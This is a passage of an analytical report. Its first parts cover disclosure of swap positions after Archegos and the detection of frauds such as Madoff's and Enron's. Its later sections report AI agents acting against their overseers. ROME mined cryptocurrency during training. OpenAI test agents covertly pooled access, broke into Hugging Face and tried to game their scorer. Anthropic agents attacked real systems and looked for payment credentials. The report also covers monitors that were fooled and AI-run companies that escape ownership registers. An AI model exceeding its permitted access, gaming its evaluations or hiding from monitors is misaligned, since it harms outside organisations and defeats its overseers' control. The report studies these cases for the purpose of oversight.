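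However, confidential reports help only if someone reads them and acts on them. The association's model was the CFTC's large-trader reporting system, including its reports on commodity swaps. The CFTC has since ended those swap reports, partly because it made little use of them.

The association also suggested that the two sides of a swap disclose information to each other confidentially. It argued that banks are sophisticated enough to ask clients for what they need. Archegos's banks did ask, but they could not check the answers. A repository could solve this by telling each bank its client's total position in a stock, without naming the other banks. The law against publishing positions might complicate this, but a bank could ask for the client's consent before agreeing to a swap.

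A bank that knew that total could charge the client more as its debts grew, as in Acharya and Bisin's model, though the bank's own traders might misuse the information. Giving the total only to banks would not have informed the people who bought ViacomCBS's new shares.

### The withdrawal

In June 2023 the SEC (2023) asked for more comments in light of its staff's analysis. It asked, among other things, whether investors should still have to count the swaps of affiliates with separate capital. Without that requirement, an investor could have stayed below the thresholds by dividing a position among several such affiliates.

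The SEC never adopted the rule. Its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), dated 12 June and effective on 17 June, dropped it along with 13 other proposals. The agency's only stated reason was that it no longer intended to issue final rules on them. It would have to issue a new proposal to revive the idea. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules* notes that nine days earlier the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had told Congress that the agency was returning to "regular order" in rule-making. The SEC did not say that publication would have harmed markets, so the withdrawal is little evidence of which side was right.

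### Form PF

Form PF, the confidential report on private funds, covers a fund's borrowing more directly than swap reports do. In 2023 the SEC expanded it to require large hedge fund advisers to report certain emergencies, such as a very large loss or a default on a margin call, within 72 hours. These reports can help regulators contain a crisis, but they come too late to stop a fund from building a dangerous position.

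The SEC and CFTC agreed on a more detailed version of the form in 2024 but have repeatedly postponed it. In 2026 they instead proposed narrowing the form by raising its size thresholds. Finance Magnates reported that this might reduce the number of filers by 43%.

Losing 43% of the filers would matter less if they manage only a small part of the industry's money, because the largest funds would still report. But the thresholds are based on how much money an adviser manages, and swaps can make a fund's positions much larger than that, as they did at Archegos. The proposal would also still exempt family offices. Before raising the thresholds, the agencies could check how many of the advisers they plan to excuse run funds with high leverage or a large share of one market.

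### Borrowing across borders

A fund can also divide its borrowing among countries. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the world's largest economies, has been trying to combine national data on hedge funds' leverage, but it missed its mid-2026 deadline. In November, Wood (2026) reported in *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* that data-sharing rules were hampering attempts to deal with threats in government bond markets.

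Regulators often collect data under laws that limit who may see it. Suppose a fund borrows $40 billion in each of New York, London and Tokyo, and the three regulators may exchange only anonymous totals. They would learn that hedge funds had borrowed at least $120 billion, but not whether one fund owed it all or 30 funds owed $4 billion each. To find out, they would need to share the fund's identity. The FSB has no power to order its members to share identities, so national governments would have to change their laws or agree on exceptions.

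### What evidence would decide it

Neither side measured the main effect it predicted. The SEC staff counted the investors who would have to file, but didn't estimate how much publication would cost them or whether it would lead banks to lend more carefully.

Researchers could test the funds' objections by comparing what investors paid to build large positions in German companies before and after 2012, when Germany began requiring disclosure of cash-settled swaps. Companies in European countries that had not yet changed their rules would serve as a comparison group. If costs rose sharply once investors had to disclose, or many investors stopped just below the disclosure threshold, that would support the objections. If costs hardly changed, the objections would look exaggerated. Britain's 2009 rule change would be a poorer test because markets were then recovering from the financial crisis.

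A second test would use banks' records to check whether they raised margins or cut lending after a client disclosed a large position. Collapses as large as Archegos are too rare to show whether a rule prevents them, so these changes are probably the best available measure. If banks responded this way, the supporters would have evidence that disclosure makes lenders more careful. Otherwise, publishing positions might still help other shareholders but would be unlikely to prevent another Archegos. Regulators could also publish how often their staff added up a client's positions from confidential reports and asked for a reduction before any loss occurred.

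## Tests of whether the data could have given warning

When Archegos failed, European regulators already had the kind of swap reports that the United States lacked. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) later checked those reports to see whether Archegos had stood out, and other researchers have re-examined Madoff's returns and Enron's accounts. Most of these studies test only whether a warning method would have caught the case, not whether it would have flagged too many others for anyone to act on its warnings.

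### Archegos in European swap reports

ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) draws on hundreds of swap trades between Archegos and eight EU firms in six banking groups. The total value of these swaps rose by about 180% during 2020, then dropped at the start of 2021 because British banks, which had handled most of the reported business, left the EU's reporting system after Brexit. Anyone watching only the total would have thought Archegos was cutting back just as it began its fastest buying.

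The remaining banks' reports still showed their swaps with Archegos growing by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. ESMA dates the warning signs to early 2021, about two months before the default. On 26 February, five stocks made up 80% of Archegos's bets on rising prices.

A regulator could also have found some reassurance in these reports. Archegos had bet against index funds and financial companies, and going by ESMA's percentages, these short positions were about four-fifths the size of its bets on rising prices. The short positions would have protected Archegos if the whole market had fallen, but gave little protection against a fall in its five main stocks.

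ESMA followed one unnamed stock. Archegos opened its first swap on the stock in August 2020, and by late January the position was ten times as large. By 17 March it had roughly quadrupled from its January size, while the share price had risen 80% in about six weeks. A week before the default, the reported swaps covered more than 3% of the shares available to trade, or almost two days' average trading volume.

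ESMA does not estimate what share of Archegos's positions the European data missed, and secrecy rules allowed it to publish only relative amounts. The data may have missed a very large part of the position in the unnamed stock. The SEC found that Archegos had exposure to more than half the shares of five companies. If that stock was one of them, the European reports covered only about 6% of the position. A regulator could have noticed how fast the position was growing, but not that it was too large to sell. Leverage was also hard to calculate because Archegos, as a family office, did not have to report its capital.

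ESMA concluded that regulators can use such data to monitor leverage and concentration. But its analysts started with Archegos's name and did not count how many other clients had positions that were growing as fast or were as concentrated. That number matters because staff could have called every bank involved if there were ten such clients, but the signal would have been of little use if there were a thousand.

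### Madoff's returns and the strategy he claimed

Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, compared what Madoff's claimed strategy could have earned with 215 months of returns reported by Fairfield Sentry, a fund that invested with him. They simulated an investor who held the S&P 500 index from December 1990 to October 2008. Each month the investor bought a put option 5% below the index's level and sold a call option 5% above it. Bernard and Boyle did not include trading costs.

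In the table, volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, a measure of how much they vary. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of Treasury bills, divided by the volatility. The index's ratio is worked out from their other figures.

| | Average yearly return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% | 2.47 |
| The claimed strategy, simulated | 11.68% | 10.72% | 0.66 |
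| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% | about 0.35 |

Madoff's average return was unremarkable, but the strategy he claimed to use would have been more than four times as volatile and would have followed the market more than twice as closely.

The simulation overstated the return Madoff's strategy could have earned because it used the same expected volatility to price both options. In practice, investors pay extra for protection against a fall, so the puts he claimed to buy were relatively expensive and the calls he claimed to sell were relatively cheap. More realistic option prices lowered the strategy's simulated annual return by about five percentage points.

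Bernard and Boyle also calculated a theoretical limit. In the standard model of option prices, the highest Sharpe ratio that anyone can get over a year by combining an index with its options is:

maximum = √(e^(((μ − r)/σ)²) − 1)

Here μ is the index's expected return, r is the interest rate on safe assets and σ is the index's volatility. With values of 10%, 4% and 20%, the maximum is 0.31. For the maximum to reach Fairfield's 2.47 at the same volatility, the index would have had to beat safe assets by about 28% a year.

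Another 2009 study, by Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang, found that skill at choosing shares would have had to add 8.5% a year to explain Madoff's reported returns, even before allowing for realistic option prices. Bernard and Boyle argue that someone with such skill would not have needed to buy so much protection.

The data for most of these calculations existed years before Madoff confessed, and some people made simpler comparisons at the time. An early complaint in the SEC's files, evidently by Markopolos, described a similar product that his firm had sold. That product had earned about two-thirds of the market's return with a third of the risk, and it lost money in months when the market fell.

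An article in the SEC's files compared Fairfield with 41 other funds, using returns up to February 2001. Fairfield had the best risk-adjusted record but only the third-lowest volatility, so a rule that flagged the least volatile fund would have missed it.

After the fraud came out, the risk-management firm Riskdata compared Madoff's record with those of other hedge funds that traded shares. Most of the funds with a similar risk profile were his own or invested with him, according to Euromoney's *Risk management Madoff returns made up*. This is better evidence than a test of Madoff alone because it suggests that the comparison would have flagged few unrelated funds, although Riskdata already knew which fund it was looking for.

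### The Beneish score and Enron

Unlike Madoff's investors, who could compare his returns with a strategy he had described, Enron's investors had only its accounts to go on. *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (Beneish, 1999) proposed a formula for judging from published accounts whether a company is likely to be manipulating its profits. The formula combines eight weighted ratios, most of which compare this year with last year. The weights below come from *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research* (Beneish, 2023).

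| Ratio | Weight | What raises the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Receivables | 0.920 | Customers take longer to pay |
| Gross margin | 0.528 | The profit margin on sales shrinks |
| Asset quality | 0.404 | More of the assets are long-term items other than property and equipment |
| Sales growth | 0.892 | Sales rise |
| Depreciation | 0.115 | The company writes down its equipment more slowly |
| Overheads | −0.172 | Selling and administrative costs grow faster than sales |
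| Accruals | 4.679 | Profits exceed the cash coming in from the business |
| Leverage | −0.327 | Debts grow relative to assets |

To get the score, an analyst multiplies each ratio by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 4.84. A score above −1.78 marks the company as a likely manipulator. If nothing has changed since last year and profits match cash, the accruals ratio is 0, the others are 1 and the score is −2.48. If sales then rise by half and customers take 30% longer to pay, the score is −1.76 and the formula flags the company. It would also flag an honest company whose sales grew by 80% and whose other ratios were unchanged.

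In 1998 six Cornell students chose Enron for a term project, and one of them had an internship interview there, according to *Malcolm Gladwell on Enron*. They had no known reason to suspect fraud at the time. On page 12 of their 23-page report, they wrote that the Beneish score showed Enron "may be manipulating its earnings", as quoted in *Enron huge failure for press* (2008).

The students did not treat this as a sign of disaster. Joe Nocera, the *New York Times* columnist who had criticized Gladwell's argument, looked up their report and found that it praised much of Enron's business. They recommended selling mainly because they saw little room for the shares to rise soon, and they set a price target of $42 when the shares were at $48. They were neutral about the longer term.

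The score is also poorly suited to finding hidden debt. Rising leverage slightly lowers it, and Enron's prepays, which disguised loans as operating cash flow, would have lowered it too by reducing the accruals ratio. For a company with $60 billion of assets, each $1 billion of such loans in a year would reduce the score by about 0.08.

Beneish's own examples include some misses. The telecoms company WorldCom scored −2.65 for 2001, the year before its fraud came to light, and the British construction company Carillion scored −2.11 for 2016, both below the cut-off for flagging a company. The formula flagged the German payments company Wirecard on its 2017 accounts, more than two years before it collapsed in June 2020. It also flagged the Indian company Satyam for 2007, but not for 2008, when its score of −1.84 was just below the cut-off. Satyam admitted in January 2009 that it had inflated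 its profits for years.

### How many honest companies the models flag

*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compared seven models for predicting fraud. Even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for every fraud they caught. Beneish gives an example with about 310 fraudulent companies and 136,000 yearly records of companies not known to have committed fraud. A model that catches 70% of the frauds and wrongly flags 40% of the other records finds 217 frauds and raises 54,400 false alarms, or about 250 for each fraud.

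He puts the average benefit to an auditor of catching a fraud at $156 million, and the average cost of a false alarm at $1.2 million. In this example, the model would save auditors $34 billion but cost them $65 billion. At those averages, it would pay for itself only if it raised fewer than 130 false alarms for each fraud it caught. From 1999, Beneish discussed such models with Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and two other large firms. The firms were unwilling to use the models unless they produced fewer false alarms, because the firms worried about lawsuits.

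The models may be worthwhile for other users. Regulators can investigate only a limited number of companies, which also limits their costs from false alarms. Beneish reports that several models would benefit regulators but only two would benefit investors. One of the two is his own, so he has an interest in the result.

### Predicting fraud from advisers' filings

Dimmock and Gerken (2012), in *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, tested whether investors could predict fraud from Form ADV, the disclosure form that registered investment advisers file with the SEC. Disclosures about past violations, conflicts of interest and outside monitoring helped to predict it. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the frauds and more than 40% of the losses. An investor who avoids an honest manager by mistake usually loses little, because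 there are many others to choose from.

Flagging 5% of firms at random would have caught about 5% of the frauds, so the model did almost six times better than chance. If fraud is rare, the model also flagged just under 5% of honest firms. Its usefulness to a regulator depends on how rare fraud is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 advisory firms are frauds. The model would flag 500 firms, 29 of them frauds and 471 honest, or about 16 false alarms per fraud caught. If only 0.1% were frauds, there would be about 170 false alarms per fraud caught.

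Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) retested the model on frauds discovered after the original article came out and found that it still had significant predictive power. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old cases, although a model can clearly beat chance and still miss most frauds. They also found that frauds by a single rogue employee were easier to predict than firm-wide frauds.

Madoff's fraud involved his whole firm, but he did not register as an adviser until 2006, so for most of the fraud there was no Form ADV to analyse. Archegos, as a family office, was exempt from registration. Hwang's earlier insider-trading case is the kind of violation the model takes into account, but Archegos's banks already knew about it.

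### Machine learning and repeated frauds

Machine learning can find complicated patterns, but it can also memorize its training cases. Bao, Ke and colleagues trained a model on 28 raw numbers from US companies' accounts, such as total assets, instead of ratios. They explained on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) that they chose readily available figures so that anyone could apply the model to any listed company at low cost.

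A fraud-detection model was trained on earlier years and tested on 2003 to 2008. Each year, the 1% of companies with the highest scores were flagged. The SEC later found 16 of the accounts flagged over the six years, or 4.5%, to be fraudulent. For an older model based on ratios, the figure was 2.63%.

Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found a flaw in the test. Many frauds last several years, so the same company can appear in both the training and test data. A flexible model may then learn to recognize the company instead of the fraud. Bao and colleagues had tried to prevent this by relabelling a company's fraudulent years as honest in the training data if the fraud continued into the test period. But they gave 17 of their 413 cases two identification numbers each, so their software treated each of those cases as two unrelated frauds.

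One of the 17 was the car-parts maker Delphi, whose fraud ran from 2000 to 2004. The SEC did not act until 2006, so nobody could have trained a model on it in 2003. The 17 cases accounted for 10 of the 16 correct results. When Walker restored the original numbers, the model found only 9 frauds, or 2.5% of the accounts it flagged.

Bao and colleagues told Walker that they had split the cases because missing figures left gaps in the data. Walker's objection is convincing, because a fraud is still a single case when some of its figures are missing. He concluded that the older model performed better, but the difference is less than one correct result. A safer conclusion is that machine learning had no clear advantage in this test.

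A model trained on swap reports or other confidential data could have the same problem. A fair test would exclude all records of a client and its affiliates from the training data before testing the model on that client. For each date, it would also use only the reports that regulators had at the time.

### Cases that never came to light

Studies of past cases mostly cover funds and companies that collapsed or were caught. According to ESMA, Archegos lost 53% of its value in 2017 and 44% in 2019, and recovered both times. If Hwang had then sold his holdings gradually and retired, the public would probably never have learned how he built them. Nobody knows how many other investors have built large hidden positions and closed them quietly.

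Studying only failures can make a warning sign look much more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 funds build large hidden positions, and five collapse while 95 close their positions without trouble. If all five failed funds had more than quadrupled their positions in two months, a study of failures would find the sign in every case. But if 40 of the other 95 had done the same, only five of the 45 funds with the sign, or one in nine, would have collapsed.

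Fraud models have a related problem, because researchers count a company as honest if the SEC never took action against it. Some of a model's apparent false alarms may therefore be frauds that nobody caught. A model trained on these cases also partly learns which frauds the SEC tends to pursue.

Analysts working in hindsight also know which company, period and measure to choose. Mamaysky points out in *What Does Enron Teach Us About Nvidia* that almost any share that has risen a lot probably looked a little like Enron's at some point, and that it is easy to write code to find such matches. The stock-screening company Quant Investing reports that the Beneish score flagged 12 of the 17 most prominent frauds of 1998 to 2002 in advance. It is hard to judge from this how useful the score was without knowing how many honest companies it also flagged in those years.

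The Cornell students wrote their report before Enron failed, but it is well known because of that failure. Other students have presumably applied the same formula to companies that turned out to be honest, and their work received no magazine coverage.

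## Experiments and incidents in which AI agents sought money or computing power

After Archegos, Madoff's firm and Enron collapsed, researchers could search their records for warning signs. The evidence on AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a payment account, comes from tests and incidents instead. In the tests, people told an agent to earn money or obtain computers, so the results show what it can do under conditions the designers chose. In the incidents, an agent took or sought something nobody had asked it to get. Incident reports are evidence that this happened, but they rarely show how often it does.

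### Tests of obtaining money and computing power

To copy itself to other computers, an AI agent would have to obtain the computers, by paying for them or in some other way, then move the copy onto them and keep it running. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests these skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench. An agent would also need the first skill, obtaining resources, to build up money or computing power for any other purpose.

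Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and stay there. The tests used controlled, simplified settings, and AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself spontaneously.

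An agent that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks may complete a whole plan much more or less often than that, depending partly on whether it can retry failed steps. If a plan has four steps and the agent has a 60% chance of success on each attempt, it completes the plan 13% of the time with one attempt per step and 77% of the time with up to three independent attempts per step. A real bank or cloud company might block the agent after its first failure.

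AISI's figures cover models released up to October 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a newer, qualitative assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to judge whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such agents would probably use computing power that nobody had granted them.

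METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies took part voluntarily, and any could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, so the findings cover only companies that chose to stay.

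### Agents running shops

Other tests give an agent some money and measure whether it can make more. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, and some early runs failed badly. In one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unable to stock the machine and sent out notices that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the model complained by email about unauthorised charges.

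The current version, described on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as suppliers who work against the agent. Andon Labs, which runs the test, has calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in that year.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, where several agents sell on the same street and can email each other under pseudonyms. In results published in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The $63,000 estimate was for a different version, so competition may explain part of the gap. The agents also began to coordinate prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

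In *AutoVend* (2026), agents managed a network of vending machines with shared stock and had to pay for every visit to refill one. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple, much cheaper program that followed fixed rules for controlling stock. An agent can evidently keep a simulated business going for a year and still manage it worse than such a program.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the agent lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

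In the second phase, the agent got newer models and better tools, including software for keeping track of customers. Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and opened others in New York and London. Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The company kept changing the set-up, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better models. The agent still made legal mistakes, and customers still manipulated it.

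One AI agent ran a kiosk at a newspaper's office with a starting balance of $1,000, while another acted as chief executive. According to Futurism, the kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

These trials are good evidence that agents can handle money for long periods, with uneven results, but they tell us little about hidden accumulation because people gave the agents the money and the task and could check the accounts at any time. The one worrying sign is how some agents behaved when they could profit by breaking a rule. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices in a business test after earlier calling the practice unethical.

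### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* (2025), by an Alibaba-affiliated team, is the clearest published account of an agent mining cryptocurrency without being told to. It describes how the team built ROME, an open-source model for programming and similar work. In the final stage of training, reinforcement learning, ROME attempted tasks in closed-off computing environments, and the team adjusted the model to favour behaviour that scored well.

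Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for new coins. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic.

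The agent diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining, which raised the team's costs. It also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in the prompts or required for the tasks.

*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. An instrumental action normally serves another goal, and money or computing power would be useful for many goals. But the paper names no goal that the mining served, and mining took computing power away from training. The phrase therefore describes when the behaviour arose better than it explains why. The published description is also consistent with an agent having installed a program without knowing it contained mining code, though the team clearly thinks the agent acted on its own initiative.

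The account of the incident doesn't specify how much cryptocurrency the agent mined, who received it or how long the mining lasted. Unrequested mining happened in more than one run of one model, but the account gives no rate. The team then created training examples in which an ordinary task could lead the agent to do something unsafe, and paired them with safe solutions.

The firewall could detect the traffic but not its cause. The training logs recorded what the agent did, but the team had no reason to search them for mining until the alerts arrived.

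### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations during security tests. In such tests, an agent has to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. The testers had switched off or reduced the safeguards used in the versions available to ordinary users.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. In May and June, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for each other and reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, which wiped the messages, but agents stuck on a very hard security test soon set up another message board. They shared login credentials and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By 19 July, agents also had administrator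 access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The message board let agents combine the work and computing power of separate test runs, so together they could do far more than OpenAI had intended any one of them to do. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in the week of 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the message board that week, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

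Most of this effort was aimed at passing the test. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, and some wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had found it. They spent days on further work that did not raise their scores.

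In late July Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models at both companies seemed focused on their assigned tests rather than on independent goals. But OpenAI's fuller account a month later described some agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access, information and credentials that might help the group. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Agents that collect resources for one narrow purpose can evidently start treating them as shared resources for whatever the group does next.

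In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the 5 July security response didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later found that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

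### The Anthropic and AISI incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, from January 2026. In all four, the agent was told it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected.

Only the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 included a reported attempt to obtain money. The agent was trying to publish a harmful software package. This required an account, the account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number. To pay for the number, the agent tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the agent used credentials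 from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The other three incidents involved access to systems or data, with no reported attempt to obtain money or computing power. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its practice target and took credentials and user data. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task.

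In July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the agents had repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original incident, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

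One of Anthropic's monitoring programs failed in a similar way when Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 incident. It raised no alarm because it concluded from the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The SEC had similarly relied on Madoff's own copies of depository records. Also checking which outside systems the agent had contacted would have given the monitor some evidence independent of the agent's own account.

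AISI's case differed because AISI had deliberately given agents internet access, according to its *Incident Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), states that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The total doesn't show how many of the 19 actions, if any, were attempts to get money or computing power.

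### How often agents might do this

AISI's 10 runs out of 122 amount to 8%, while the first three Anthropic incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Neither figure is a rate for agents in general, because AISI's agents all had internet access and were working on two security challenges, and Anthropic's total covers every run in which it thought an agent might have reached the internet. Many of those runs may have given the agent no reason to try.

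Experiments that recreate an incident can give a better estimate, but only for that situation. Anthropic built a security exercise with no permitted solution and repeated it with several models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems during the test could fall by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and software.

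In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra launched unauthorized attacks through software its targets relied on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. None of these experiments measures how often an agent doing ordinary office work or trading would try to obtain money for itself.

### Has any agent secretly built up wealth?

None of these cases shows an AI system secretly building substantial wealth over time. That would require evidence that an agent had repeatedly gained money or other assets and kept control of them, all without its owner's knowledge.

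| Case | Did anyone ask for it? | What the agents gained | Build-up over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Yes | Shop profits | Yes, in the open |
| ROME | No | Computing power for mining; any proceeds unknown | Recurred over several runs |
| OpenAI's agents | No | Pooled computing power, credentials and access | May to July 2026, with an interruption |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | Accounts and credentials, but no money | Within a single run |

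The OpenAI case comes closest to accumulation, because agents kept a shared store of discoveries and access that later agents could use. But there are no reports that the store held money, and the agents mostly used it to cheat on a test. ROME's mining could have produced money, but *Let It Flow* doesn't report that the agent kept or used any.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists, given how these incidents came to light. ROME's mining triggered a firewall alert. Anthropic found its incidents by searching stored records, and the first two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Its first search missed the January incident. An agent that quietly earned money through ordinary paid work might not trigger any security alert. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million records, mostly from tests and training, and found no further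 incidents as severe. But that search looked for unexpected internet access, so it provides little evidence about agents whose owners have given them internet access and a payment account.

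## Whether financial surveillance can detect accumulation by AI-run entities

Banks, cloud providers and company registers hold records that might reveal an AI agent quietly accumulating money through an account its owner gave it. Those records are meant to identify human customers and owners, so the case for using them on AI-run entities rests mostly on analogy.

A person could use many AI agents to gather money, computing power or companies through accounts that look unrelated, like those the grain speculator Arthur Cutten used. An AI system could also do this with no human in charge. In the first case, investigators can still question the person responsible, and a court can punish them. The second case is more speculative, and much of the reasoning about it comes from law professors.

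### Companies without a human controller

Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American company law already lets anyone put software in sole control of a limited liability company. Through the company, the software could own property and make contracts. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) defends this claim against critics who expect courts to find some way to block such arrangements.

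*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) explains how a company run by an AI system could help the system build up wealth unnoticed. The company gives the software a legal identity, so it can do business with people who don't realize that no human is in charge. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another country if the rules change. LoPucki expected AI-run companies to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison software.

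LoPucki thought the best way to detect AI-run entities was to require every company to name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. A company with no such person would have to admit this or name somebody falsely, and investigators could then judge whether the person named was really in charge. He cites investigators' experience that front men usually confess when the police confront them. A front man who had dealt only with software might have little to confess, but investigators could treat his ignorance as a clue.

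The usual definition of a beneficial owner assumes that a human stands behind every company. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines the beneficial owner as a natural person. This works when a person uses many agents, but a company that no human controls has no beneficial owner it can correctly report.

LoPucki wrote when the best-known AI systems played games such as Go, and he relied on commentators who thought similar software could run a profitable business. AI agents have since run small shops, and METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start rogue deployments. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive for such deployments to training that rewards agents for solving problems by whatever means they can find. A developer can search its own computers for a hidden deployment, but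 no single organisation sees everything that an outside company owns and does.

### The American retreat from naming owners

The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, required millions of companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights financial crime. LoPucki had thought ownership disclosure had little chance in the United States, citing an estimated 1% chance that an earlier bill would pass.

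In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies and American owners from beneficial ownership reporting. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and that they need to name only their foreign owners. *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026) puts the share of companies now exempt at 99.9%. This outcome is close to what LoPucki predicted, although the prediction about Congress was wrong.

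American banks must themselves identify the owners of companies that open accounts. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed three changes to this requirement, summarised in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). Banks would no longer have to identify a company's owners again each time it opened another account, an exception FinCEN had already granted. The rule would also state explicitly that banks may ask for more information about owners, and specify what they must obtain about each one. The last change relates to immigration status, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

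None of the three is about whether software runs the company. Dropping the repeat checks does little harm if control never changes. But a company keeps its name and accounts when a person hands control to an AI system, so the bank's information could go out of date without anyone lying.

### Four financial tools and their AI counterparts

Financial regulators add together accounts under common control, require reports above a threshold, confirm claims with third parties and cap the size of positions. Each of these measures has a possible counterpart for AI-run entities.

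| Financial tool | AI counterpart | Status in the US, late 2026 | Who would hold the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up accounts under common control | Company ownership registers; agent identifiers | Nearly all companies exempt from reporting owners; a register of AI-run companies is only a proposal | FinCEN, for some foreign companies; the proposed register |
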